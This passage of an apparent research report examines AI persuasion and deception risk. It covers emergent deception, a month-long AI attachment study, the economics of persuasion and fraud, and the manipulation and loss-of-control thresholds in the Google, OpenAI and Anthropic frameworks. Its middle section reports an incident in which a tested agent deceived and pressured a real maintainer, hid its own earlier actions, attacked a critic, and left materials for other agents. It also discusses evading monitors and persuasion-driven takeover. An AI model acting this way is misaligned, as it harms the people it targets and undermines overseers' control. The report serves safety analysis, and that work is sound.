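Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. In arithmetic, for example, a test that requires every digit to be right works like the ten-step task. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, scores rose smoothly with model size.

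Smooth progress on the individual steps of a long task can warn forecasters of a jump in the ability to complete the whole task. But the jump could still be harmful. A fraud that fails at the ninth step gains nothing, so a system's ability to commit the whole fraud could appear quite suddenly.

The best-known claim of a jump in deceptive ability is in Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), which describes deception strategies as present in GPT-4 but "non-existent in earlier LLMs". *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that the cause is still unclear and might be larger models, memorisation from larger datasets, or newer training methods such as learning from human feedback.

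The ten-step calculation does not obviously explain Hagendorff's results, because each story required only one choice, although a single choice can depend on several inferences. The models also differed in size, data and training, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the ability would have appeared suddenly if only one of these had changed. Results from a game called Hoodwinked suggest a more gradual change. According to the same survey, O'Gara found that killers controlled by GPT-4 got away with their crimes more often than killers controlled by smaller models.

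### Recovering from mistakes

The ten-step calculation assumes that one failure ends the task, which is rarely true for people or for AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. An agent can recover by repairing failures, just as a deceiver can by explaining away slips. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and repairs half of its failures has an effective reliability of 95% per step, which raises its chance of completing ten steps from 35% to 60%. If it repairs nine failures in ten, the chance rises to 90%, the same as for an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs nothing. A test that stops at the first mistake can't measure this improvement.

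An agent can easily repair mistakes the target never sees, such as a failed search or a bad draft, by trying again. But if the target notices a contradiction, they become more suspicious of everything that follows, which makes both the later steps and any repairs less reliable. High recovery scores on programming tasks, where a failed attempt usually only wastes time, may therefore overstate how well an agent would recover from being doubted.

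Another, cruder way to recover is to start again with somebody else. Trying many targets can make up for poor integration of abilities only when the targets are interchangeable and do not warn each other. At 70% reliability per step, a ten-step fraud would work on about 28 of every 1,000 targets, which could be enough for a fraudster who doesn't care which 28 they are. A model trying to deceive its developers can't switch to other developers, and one failure may lead them to retrain it or shut it down.

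### Memory, tools and other agents

An agent can get some of its abilities from outside the model. It can use a written record to keep a story consistent and an ordinary program to track who has seen what, an approach that greatly improved models' answers about nested beliefs. Tools also let an agent do things it could not do through conversation alone, such as looking up a target or opening an account.

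Several agents can divide the work, as in Starace and Soule's system, where one stage studies the target and another writes the reply. This makes each part simpler and easier to improve separately, but a mistake about the target in the first stage carries over into the reply. None of the experiments described here compared a team of agents with a single agent on the same task of deceiving real people, so it is hard to say how much dividing the work helps.

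These additions also make integration harder to define. An operator can do much of the coordinating in advance by deciding which program calls which and what each one stores, and the model then only has to do its own part well.

### A month of conversation

Repeated contact might also substitute for skill, because people become attached to those they talk to often. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this. Of its 3,534 British participants, 2,028 talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,506 talked to one only once.

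The researchers varied how much the AI sought a relationship with the user. They identified a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with befriending the user, and added more or less of it. At one extreme, the model joked, claimed feelings and talked about itself, and at the other it was cold and formal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave only some of the models access to earlier conversations.

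Participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time but became more attached to them. On a 0–100 scale, they rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions over the month, and it grew faster. Most of that growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

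Participants who had used these versions for a month also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later. At the end of the study, 44% of the daily users chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it once. This last comparison is weaker than the others because participants were not randomly assigned between the studies.

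Attachment peaked with moderately friendly versions, and the most effusive one put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak. They also calculate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more would want the AI more while liking it less.

Participants easily noticed when the AI had access to earlier conversations, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. But access had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable they found the AI, and mostly small or null effects on other outcomes. Kirk and colleagues suggest that friendliness creates an illusion of personal attention, because people whose AI had no memory still rated the friendlier versions as more personalised.

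This is evidence that people can become attached to a model that barely combines these abilities. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, was far smaller than the leading models even then. It had no long-term plan and only behaved warmly every weekday.

But attachment is not the same as influence over what someone believes or does. Gausen notes that deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking often occur together, and that an AI might use rapport to become more persuasive. The experiment did not test whether attached participants were easier to persuade or deceive. The closest measure was reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice. Friendliness raised reliance by only 2.7 points.

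A system may gain a more direct advantage from the personal information people reveal. Participants reported feeling comfortable sharing such information whichever version they used, with an average rating of 68 out of 100. In the first week, those who discussed personal matters were 4 points more comfortable than those who discussed politics, and in the fourth week the gap was 9 points. If a target volunteers information, a system that is bad at asking questions, as o3 was in MindGames, has less need to ask for it.

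### Agents that tried to win over software maintainers

In the clearest real case so far of an agent combining these abilities, an AI agent tried to get a volunteer to accept malicious code. This happened in July 2026, while AISI was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do.

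In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

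That agent researched the maintainers of a public software project, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. SC Media (2026) reports that the challenger was a 24-year-old member of the public and that the agent used another account to try to discredit them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

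The agent kept to a goal, identified who had the power to approve its code, and tried to repair its story when it failed. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It combined these abilities to a much greater degree than the hidden-role games require, but the deception failed because the targets could inspect the code and did. The attempt also illustrates how hard it is to recover from a visible mistake, since someone was already suspicious each time the agent tried to repair its story.

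The incident complicates the convergence claim. AISI is not yet certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If it thought the maintainer was part of the test, it attempted a sustained deception of a real person while badly mistaken about its situation. An agent with better situational awareness might have been harder to catch, given that AISI discovered the activity by monitoring its own network.

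Some of the coordination was between agents. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used these. The agents ran separately, but the public internet gave them a shared memory that nobody at AISI had planned.

How alarming this is depends partly on what caused it. Some instructions contained errors that led the agents to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, and AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge legitimately.

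In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports two expert reactions. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stresses the permissive set-up. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is more struck that models from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes even though their makers have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

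Mitchell and AISI are mostly answering different questions. Mitchell's point is about propensity, since a different set-up might have produced no deception. It is less reassuring about ability, because a criminal could choose an equally permissive set-up. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow, and the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than on any technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

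## How much influence it takes to cause severe harm

How persuasive a system must be before it is dangerous depends on how its influence leads to harm. Slight effects on many people can add up, as in a vaccination campaign or a national election, where a propagandist might have to sway tens of thousands of people to change the result. A fraudster can take money from many scattered victims. A single decision can also cause the harm if the person making it is an official or supervises an AI system. One approval from the software maintainer would have put malicious code into a public project.

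| | Elections and public health | Fraud | Decisive people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on each person | A slight shift is enough | Has to make the victim act | Has to change one particular decision |
| Reach | A large share of the population | A tiny share of a huge number of people | One person or a handful |
| Duration | Until the vote, or for years in public health | Until the money is gone | Until the decision is hard to reverse |
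| Access | The attention of people with little reason to listen | Any channel to strangers | Contact with specific people, some of them well guarded |
| Abilities that matter most | Supplying a lot of information cheaply | Keeping up a simple deception, many times over | Theory of mind and integration, plus situational awareness if the target supervises the model |

### Many small effects

A campaign's effect on average opinion is roughly

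change in the average = shift per person × share of people reached × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose an AI shifts people's opinions by 10 percentage points, about as much as in the largest British experiments. If it reaches 2% of the population and 40% of the shift lasts, the population's average opinion moves by 10 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.08 points. A system twice as persuasive would move it by only 0.16 points. To move the average by a full point without becoming more persuasive, the AI would have to reach a quarter of the population.

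If every conversation took place in the last few days before a vote, almost none of the effect would fade and the average would move by 0.2 points. If the conversations took place more than five months earlier, the average might move by closer to 0.03 points, since only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after that long in the contest with the debaters.

These figures describe opinions about policies, and votes are harder to change. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that campaign advertisements move vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

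Some elections are close enough for tiny effects to matter. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. A shift of 0.08 points, if it carried over into votes, would have amounted to several thousand. But a propagandist can't know in advance which election will be that close, and rival campaigns can use the same tools. Small elections are easier targets, though few local councils could do severe harm. *Tailored Truths* (2025) points out that as costs fall, many groups can afford to target races for local council and district attorney, and that turnout in council elections is only around 15%. At that turnout, a town with 10,000 eligible voters would cast 1,500 votes, and 40 people switching sides would change the margin by 80.

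In public health, the effect of manipulation has to last until people decline a vaccine or stop a treatment, because there is no equivalent of polling day. The harm also depends on where those people live. If 40,000 people in a country of 50 million refused a vaccine, the national vaccination rate would hardly change, but their refusal could allow an outbreak if they were concentrated in a few towns.

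### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading a voter when the campaign also has to pay for attention. They first compared a chatbot with existing methods. Some participants discussed college tuition for undocumented immigrants with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment on three issues, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

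The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and counted how many did. They also estimated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05pp | $100 |
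| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5pp | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video ads mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep all of its effect in the real world, while the ads would keep only 1%. Participants in the experiments had to watch the videos, so the researchers asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of the ads' effect would survive outside the experiments. The lowest answer was 1%, and the median was 14%. With the median, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may favor the chatbot.

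On the other hand, their chatbot was probably less persuasive than it could have been. Its instructions emphasised listening, rapport and vulnerability, and it typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The AI that beat the debaters had instructions to supply lots of information and wrote about 1,900 words. A chatbot like that might persuade more voters for the same money, if voters were willing to read that much.

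A bigger problem for a campaign is that few people will talk to a chatbot about politics. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to gain about 5,500 votes. On Meta, even with the $1 reward, fewer than 1% of the 8,253 people who saw the ad sent the chatbot two messages. If 130 million American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people who saw it. At the prices the researchers paid, that would cost roughly $4 million, which a national campaign could easily afford.

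### Many individual victims

A response rate too low to be useful to a candidate who needs a majority may be enough for a fraudster. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in which 1.7% of the voters targeted by an AI texting system replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a million texts would produce 17,000 replies and at least 1,700 long conversations. A fraudster who took $1,000 from one in ten of those 1,700 people would make $170,000.

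The real figure could be much lower, because people may be warier of a stranger than of a candidate. But the fraudster loses almost nothing on the many who ignore the message. Phishing messages trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file, so the deception only has to last until the victim clicks.

AI could change the economics of fraud most for longer scams, which require continued contact with each target. A human scammer can hold only a limited number of affectionate conversations a day. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per conversation to run their chatbot, so a daily exchange of that length for a month would cost about $1.50 per target. The small romance-scam experiment is some evidence that a model can do this work.

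A fraud has to grow very large before it harms a whole society. To take $100 million at the rates above, a fraudster would have to send almost 600 million texts and collect money from 100,000 people. Phone companies can block the messages and banks can stop the payments, whether or not the victims are convinced. A threshold for fraud therefore depends on these defences as well as the model.

### A few decisive people

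Average shifts in opinion are not very informative about a single official, who either signs an order or does not. The relevant quantity is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose it is 5% for any one employee of an organisation. If any of 20 employees could grant what the system wants, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If three particular employees all have to agree, and the attempts to persuade them are independent, the chance of success is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. An organisation can thus make the same model much less dangerous by requiring several approvals. Real attempts are not independent, because a story that convinces one employee may also convince her colleagues, and an employee who recognises the attempt can warn everyone else.

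Some of these people are also much harder to reach than others. A head of state has aides who decide which messages get through. By contrast, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) notes that staff in many roles at an AI company work with its models, which makes all of them potential targets.

Winning over decisive people may not require deception. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest. A persuader who knows what many people want can arrange trades among them and gain influence from each trade. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the position carried almost no formal power. Johnson looked for trades among the Senate's 203 committee seats, persuading some senators to swap so that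 he could give others the seats they wanted. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed a vote to go a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they needed what he could arrange.

An AI could track the wishes of far more people than Johnson did, and Binder expects this alone to make a sufficiently intelligent system superhumanly persuasive. Each person might benefit from their own deal with the AI and still prefer that it not become so powerful, but refusing would lose them that benefit and do almost nothing to stop others from accepting. These deals do not bypass anyone's reasoning, so they are not manipulation, and a test for only lies or emotional pressure would miss them.

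The argument is weaker as a prediction about near-term systems. Johnson's position let him deliver what he promised, and an AI would need a comparable way to deliver before its offers were worth anything. Binder also accepts that competition among AIs could limit how much any one of them gained by making better offers, though a small advantage in finding deals might compound until one system dominated.

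Of all the ways to cause severe harm through influence, targeting decision-makers depends most on combining several skills. The system has to find out who can make the decision, infer what they want, and maintain several relationships without contradicting itself.

### Why strong laboratory results have had little visible effect

If AI can beat champion debaters, we might expect to see its influence in the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 elections, and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

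The Republicans lost badly, and the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans that the polls would have partly missed. Covert propaganda has not done much better. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because they were getting none from other people.

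This is good evidence against a very large effect, but it cannot rule out a small one. An average shift of 0.08 points would be too small to detect with a polling error of four points. The AI-generated ads were also one-way messages, whereas the strongest laboratory results come from conversations. The campaigns that used AI to hold conversations by text are a closer comparison, and their main difficulty was that few people replied.

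Tadepalli attributes the gap to the experiments, calling them "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have agreed to pay attention, may not hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as trustworthy by default. A canvasser on a doorstep has none of these advantages. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also considers it harder to get people's attention than to persuade them. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, the researchers who ran the study of 77,000 British adults say that its real-world relevance may depend on whether people are willing to have long, effortful conversations about politics.

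The other explanation is that people have not yet learned to use what AI can do. Republican strategists told Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads and have a lot left to try. Text conversations with AI are even newer. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns are experimenting with systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some vendors of such services expect a revolution, while others call political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve.

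Experiments may also understate what models can do. Linch compares two measurements of GPT-4o's arguments for ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Contractors who rated the arguments for OpenAI placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum, the accounts changed people's minds about as well as the top 2% of users. Some of the accounts used false identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim.

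The Zurich experiment is valuable because its targets did not know they were in a study. But the two percentiles measure different things, and Chen and colleagues point out that ratings of how persuasive a message seems rarely match its actual effect. The experiment still suggests that a model free to lie can be more persuasive than laboratory tests indicate. However, the forum's users had asked for arguments against their views, so the experiment is no evidence that such a model could get the attention of people who had not.

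Scarce attention explains more of the gap so far, because the reply rates are direct evidence of it, while the potential of better campaigns is still speculation. The next few elections should help show whether the main obstacle is scarce attention or slow adoption. If it is attention, reply rates will stay low even as models improve and campaigns gain experience, but if it is slow adoption, both the rates and the visible effects should rise.

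Anyone who controlled a popular chatbot could get people's attention much more easily, because users come to it with their own questions. The main chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. Somebody who could bias the answers could reach these users without buying advertisements. There is little sign of this effect yet. AISI concluded from a study around one election that concerns about chatbots in politics "may be somewhat exaggerated", and that models do not yet appear to be driving belief in misinformation. The study covered one country, a handful of models and short sessions.

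### How persuasive current models are

Linch has written two essays on this question for Forethought, a research organisation. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include deception, long relationships and building a movement as well as argument. Linch's scale runs from the median person, through the median professional at their own job and the best humans (such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy or Bill Clinton talking politics in person), to superhuman persuasion. A superhuman system would have to be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects, such as being substantially better than Clinton at politics, but it would not need hypnosis or irresistible arguments.

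Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, ranks mid-2026 models between professionals and the best humans at persuasion in laboratory settings, but only between the median person and the median professional in the real world. One reason for the lower ranking is that industries that depend on persuasion don't use AI unusually heavily. Software engineers adopted AI very quickly once it could do much of their work at a professional level. Linch reasons that salespeople should have done the same if AI were equally good at selling, but they seem to use it about as much as other office workers.

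This inference is reasonable but indirect. A lot of selling happens by voice or in person, where a text model's strengths matter less, and a firm may have legal reasons to keep a chatbot away from its customers. The real-world placing also reflects both what models can do and how people currently use them. Someone setting a capability threshold needs to know what models can do, because a determined criminal may use a model very differently from a cautious sales department. But the laboratory placing is too narrow for this purpose, since it comes mostly from single text conversations.

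Linch argues that AI persuasion is within the human range today and could soon go well beyond it. On this view, superhuman manipulation would be key to many of the earliest and most likely ways for AI to take control from people. It could also be catastrophic without a takeover, by spreading false beliefs just when societies have to make decisions about advanced AI, or by entrenching values that people would have given up after more reflection. An earlier essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, describes how such entrenchment might happen. Ideologies now lose followers and change as people pass them on, but highly persuasive AI could prevent both. People who feared manipulation by a rival's AI would also have a reason to listen only to their own side. The extreme outcome would be isolated ideological groups or stable authoritarianism.

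Linch concludes that persuasion is among the most important capabilities to worry about, and that people working on AI safety should do much more to counter it. Linch has since come to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research, because of evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

The weakest step is the move from persuasion within the human range to persuasion far beyond it. The contest with the debaters supports this step only weakly, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead disappeared at human speed. Even more speed may not help much, since people can read only so fast. A system far better than Clinton would need some other advantage, such as better deals, longer relationships or a much deeper understanding of its listeners, and there is little experimental evidence of these so far. Binder at least identifies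 a mechanism that would improve with intelligence.

### The limits of mass persuasion

Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, says that research has largely debunked the once-common belief that the firm Cambridge Analytica swayed the American election and the British referendum on EU membership in 2016 with messages tailored to personal data. Simon expects fears about AI and elections to prove similarly exaggerated. Political views are hard to change, and people are generally sceptical of political messages. They also avoid or discount information from politicians and news organisations they distrust, and Simon thinks they will probably treat AI systems the same way.

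This last prediction is uncertain. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI, so people did not discount what it said just because it identified itself as an AI. But the researchers had recruited and paid those participants, and a voter who learns that the opposing party runs the chatbot may react differently.

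Simon worries more about trust. If people come to believe that AI has corrupted the news or an election, they may lose faith in both, even if the manipulation failed or never happened. That harm doesn't require the AI to be persuasive, so it could occur below any capability threshold.

The argument that AI manipulation is unlikely to cause severe harm is convincing for elections, where a persuader has to reach millions of people who have settled views and little interest in listening. It is weaker for fraud, which can succeed even if almost everyone ignores it. It is weakest for manipulation of the employees who supervise an AI system, because their job includes reading what the system writes.

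## The thresholds that developers and governments have set

Most written thresholds distinguish between people using a model to manipulate the public and a model deceiving the people who supervise it. Google has a threshold for each. OpenAI had a single scale for persuasion until 2025 and now relies mainly on monitoring how people use its models. The European Union bans some manipulation and asks companies to set thresholds for the rest.

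### Google's level for harmful manipulation

Google added a level for manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said the level grew out of the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the level if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" when people interact with it in "identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google kept this wording in version 3.1, published in April 2026.

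Almost every phrase leaves something open:

| Google's words | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "systematically" | Whether the model must succeed with most people, or only have a method that works repeatedly on a few |
| "substantially" | How large the change must be and how long it must last |
| "beliefs and behavior" | Whether a change in one of them is enough |
| "identified high stakes contexts" | Which contexts count, and who identifies them |
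| "interactions with the model" | Whether articles and advertisements written by the model count |
| "severe scale" | How many deaths, dollars or votes |

Whether current models have reached the level depends on the answers. The AI's effect in the contest with the debaters looked substantial at first but had mostly faded months later. A fraud that works on 28 people in 1,000 is systematic if "systematic" means repeatable, but not if it means succeeding with most people. In the petition experiments, the best instructions for changing opinions were not the best for getting signatures, so a model could be good at changing beliefs but bad at changing behaviour.

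"Expected harm" is ambiguous in another way. Google measures the addition against a world without generative AI. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a manipulated bank run that costs $200 billion from 1% to 2%. The additional expected harm is

(0.02 − 0.01) × $200 billion = $2 billion

The model has probably reached the level if the bank run itself has to be severe. If the expected harm has to be severe instead, the answer depends on whether $2 billion is enough, and Google gives no minimum figure.

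Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change considerably. Some vagueness is reasonable at this stage, because a number chosen now could easily be wrong. But Google could at least name the contexts and the size of change it would count as substantial before each round of tests. Otherwise it can decide what counts after seeing the results.

### Why Google recommends only moderate security

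Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can remove its safeguards. Google therefore recommends a level of security for each threshold, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND. In September 2025, Google recommended Level 2 for manipulation. Version 3.1 raised this to "Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks and a team that searches for intruders around the clock. Google recommends the same level for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but Level 3 or 4 for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

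Google does not set a higher security level for manipulation because it expects the harm to come relatively slowly and believes society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It also thinks stricter security would slow innovation, and that this drawback would outweigh the benefit.

These reasons are convincing for mass persuasion, because a propaganda campaign takes weeks, during which journalists and rival campaigns can respond. They are much less convincing for a deception aimed at one person. A deceived employee can approve a malicious change in an afternoon, and others may not know there is anything to respond to.

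Stronger security might not achieve much. Extra training can make even a small, freely downloadable model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so securing the largest models would not keep that ability from a propagandist. Google allows for this and may relax its recommendation when less protected public models have similar capabilities.

### Stealth and situational awareness

Google's manipulation level applies only when someone misuses a model. If a model itself tried to deceive Google's staff, a separate threshold for stealth and situational awareness would apply. A model reaches that threshold when it is aware enough of its circumstances and good enough at getting around basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards.

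Google DeepMind (2025) set an earlier form of this threshold in February 2025, with two levels for what it called deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 had almost the same wording as the current threshold. A model reached Level 2 if Google could not rule out the danger even when it monitored the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. The September 2025 version kept both levels but described them as illustrative and included no rules for deciding whether to accept the risk.

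In April 2026, Google removed Level 2 and turned Level 1 into a "Tracked Capability Level", a new type of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google's alert thresholds remain separate.

The change made the threshold more useful in one respect, because Google now commits to periodic risk assessments of any model that reaches it. These cover the model's propensities, the company's defences and high-risk uses inside the company. But Google no longer has a level for the point at which monitoring stops working, which is when a deceptive model would be most dangerous. Google might still notice in a periodic assessment that monitoring has stopped working, but no separate threshold requires it to check.

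In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached the threshold. The researcher also considers this arguably the most important of the new thresholds to get right.

Part of the difficulty is that the phrase "cannot rule out" makes the threshold depend on Google's evidence as well as on the model. Better tests could move an unchanged model back below the threshold. The rule is cautious because uncertainty about a model counts against its release. Two companies could also test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

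### OpenAI's persuasion scale

OpenAI's original scale, from December 2023, was more concrete. It rated persuasion by comparing what a model produces with what people produce (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare and laborious, whereas a model can produce persuasive content up to the limit of its ability at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can match or do | Why OpenAI chose it |
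|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as a reputable op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Could be used to control states and extract secrets |

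OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if its risk was rated Medium or lower after safeguards, and to developing it further only if its risk was rated High or lower. The category also included tests of deception and social engineering.

This scale covers articles as well as conversations, while Google's level may cover only conversations. The scale's lower levels are also easy to test with an experiment that compares a chatbot with an op-ed. By 2026, models that beat champion debaters in text conversations had clearly passed the comparison for the Medium level.

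It is impossible to say whether those models would have rated High, because nobody has measured the effect of a country-wide change agent, who presumably also relies on fame and an organisation. The models were far from Critical. The AI in the contest turned 48% of opponents into supporters, well short of "almost anyone", and those people lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. OpenAI called the levels speculative.

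### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, has no persuasion category. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
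4. People could not cause the same outcome with the tools available in 2021.
5. The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but did not explain which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for labelling where content comes from. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing models for persuasion before release and would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations.

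Persuasion meets some of the criteria reasonably well. Researchers can measure it, although it is uncertain whether a measured shift in people's views would lead to severe harm. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, so fraud and propaganda can count even though they existed in 2021. A month of daily conversation for about $1.50 per target probably qualifies.

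The criteria of severity and speed are harder for persuasion to meet. Damage to an election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars, and opinions often change slowly enough for others to respond. Yet a certified election result can be very hard to undo. Persuasion was always likely to fail these criteria because they suit weapons and cyberattacks better than harm to institutions.

OpenAI continued to study whether models could deceive their overseers after it stopped rating how well they could persuade the public. It created "Research Categories" in the framework for capabilities that it studies before setting thresholds. One category covers models that undermine their own safeguards, for example by deceiving people. Another covers long autonomous tasks, including successful social engineering where an attack requires it.

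### What changed in 2026

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its policies in May 2026, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document meant to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets tiers for all of them except manipulation. OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation risk, and that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

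The tiers for loss of control do cover deception. A Tier 1 model deceives only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring cannot reliably determine whether the model is evading human control. This tier closely resembles the level that Google had removed the month before.

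OpenAI's tiers also combine deception with general competence. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks, and a Tier 3 model works better than the best experts. A model that excelled at evading monitors but was mediocre at everything else would not fit any tier. This approach assumes that models will develop the ability to deceive overseers and the ability to do demanding work together. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too.

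Anthropic also has two policies. According to Anthropic, its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for manipulation. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it reached version 3.4 in July. None of the changes Anthropic lists up to May concerns persuasion.

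Anthropic's other policy, which it wrote to comply with the law, does cover harmful manipulation. Anthropic did not list manipulation among the risks when it announced this policy in December 2025, but it did in a July 2026 description.

Both companies cover manipulation in the document that the law requires but set no threshold for it in the one they write voluntarily. They seem to have kept the category more because of regulation than because of their own view of the danger. Google is a partial exception because its only framework includes a manipulation level, though it added that level two months after the EU published its code of practice.

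### European rules and Chinese red lines

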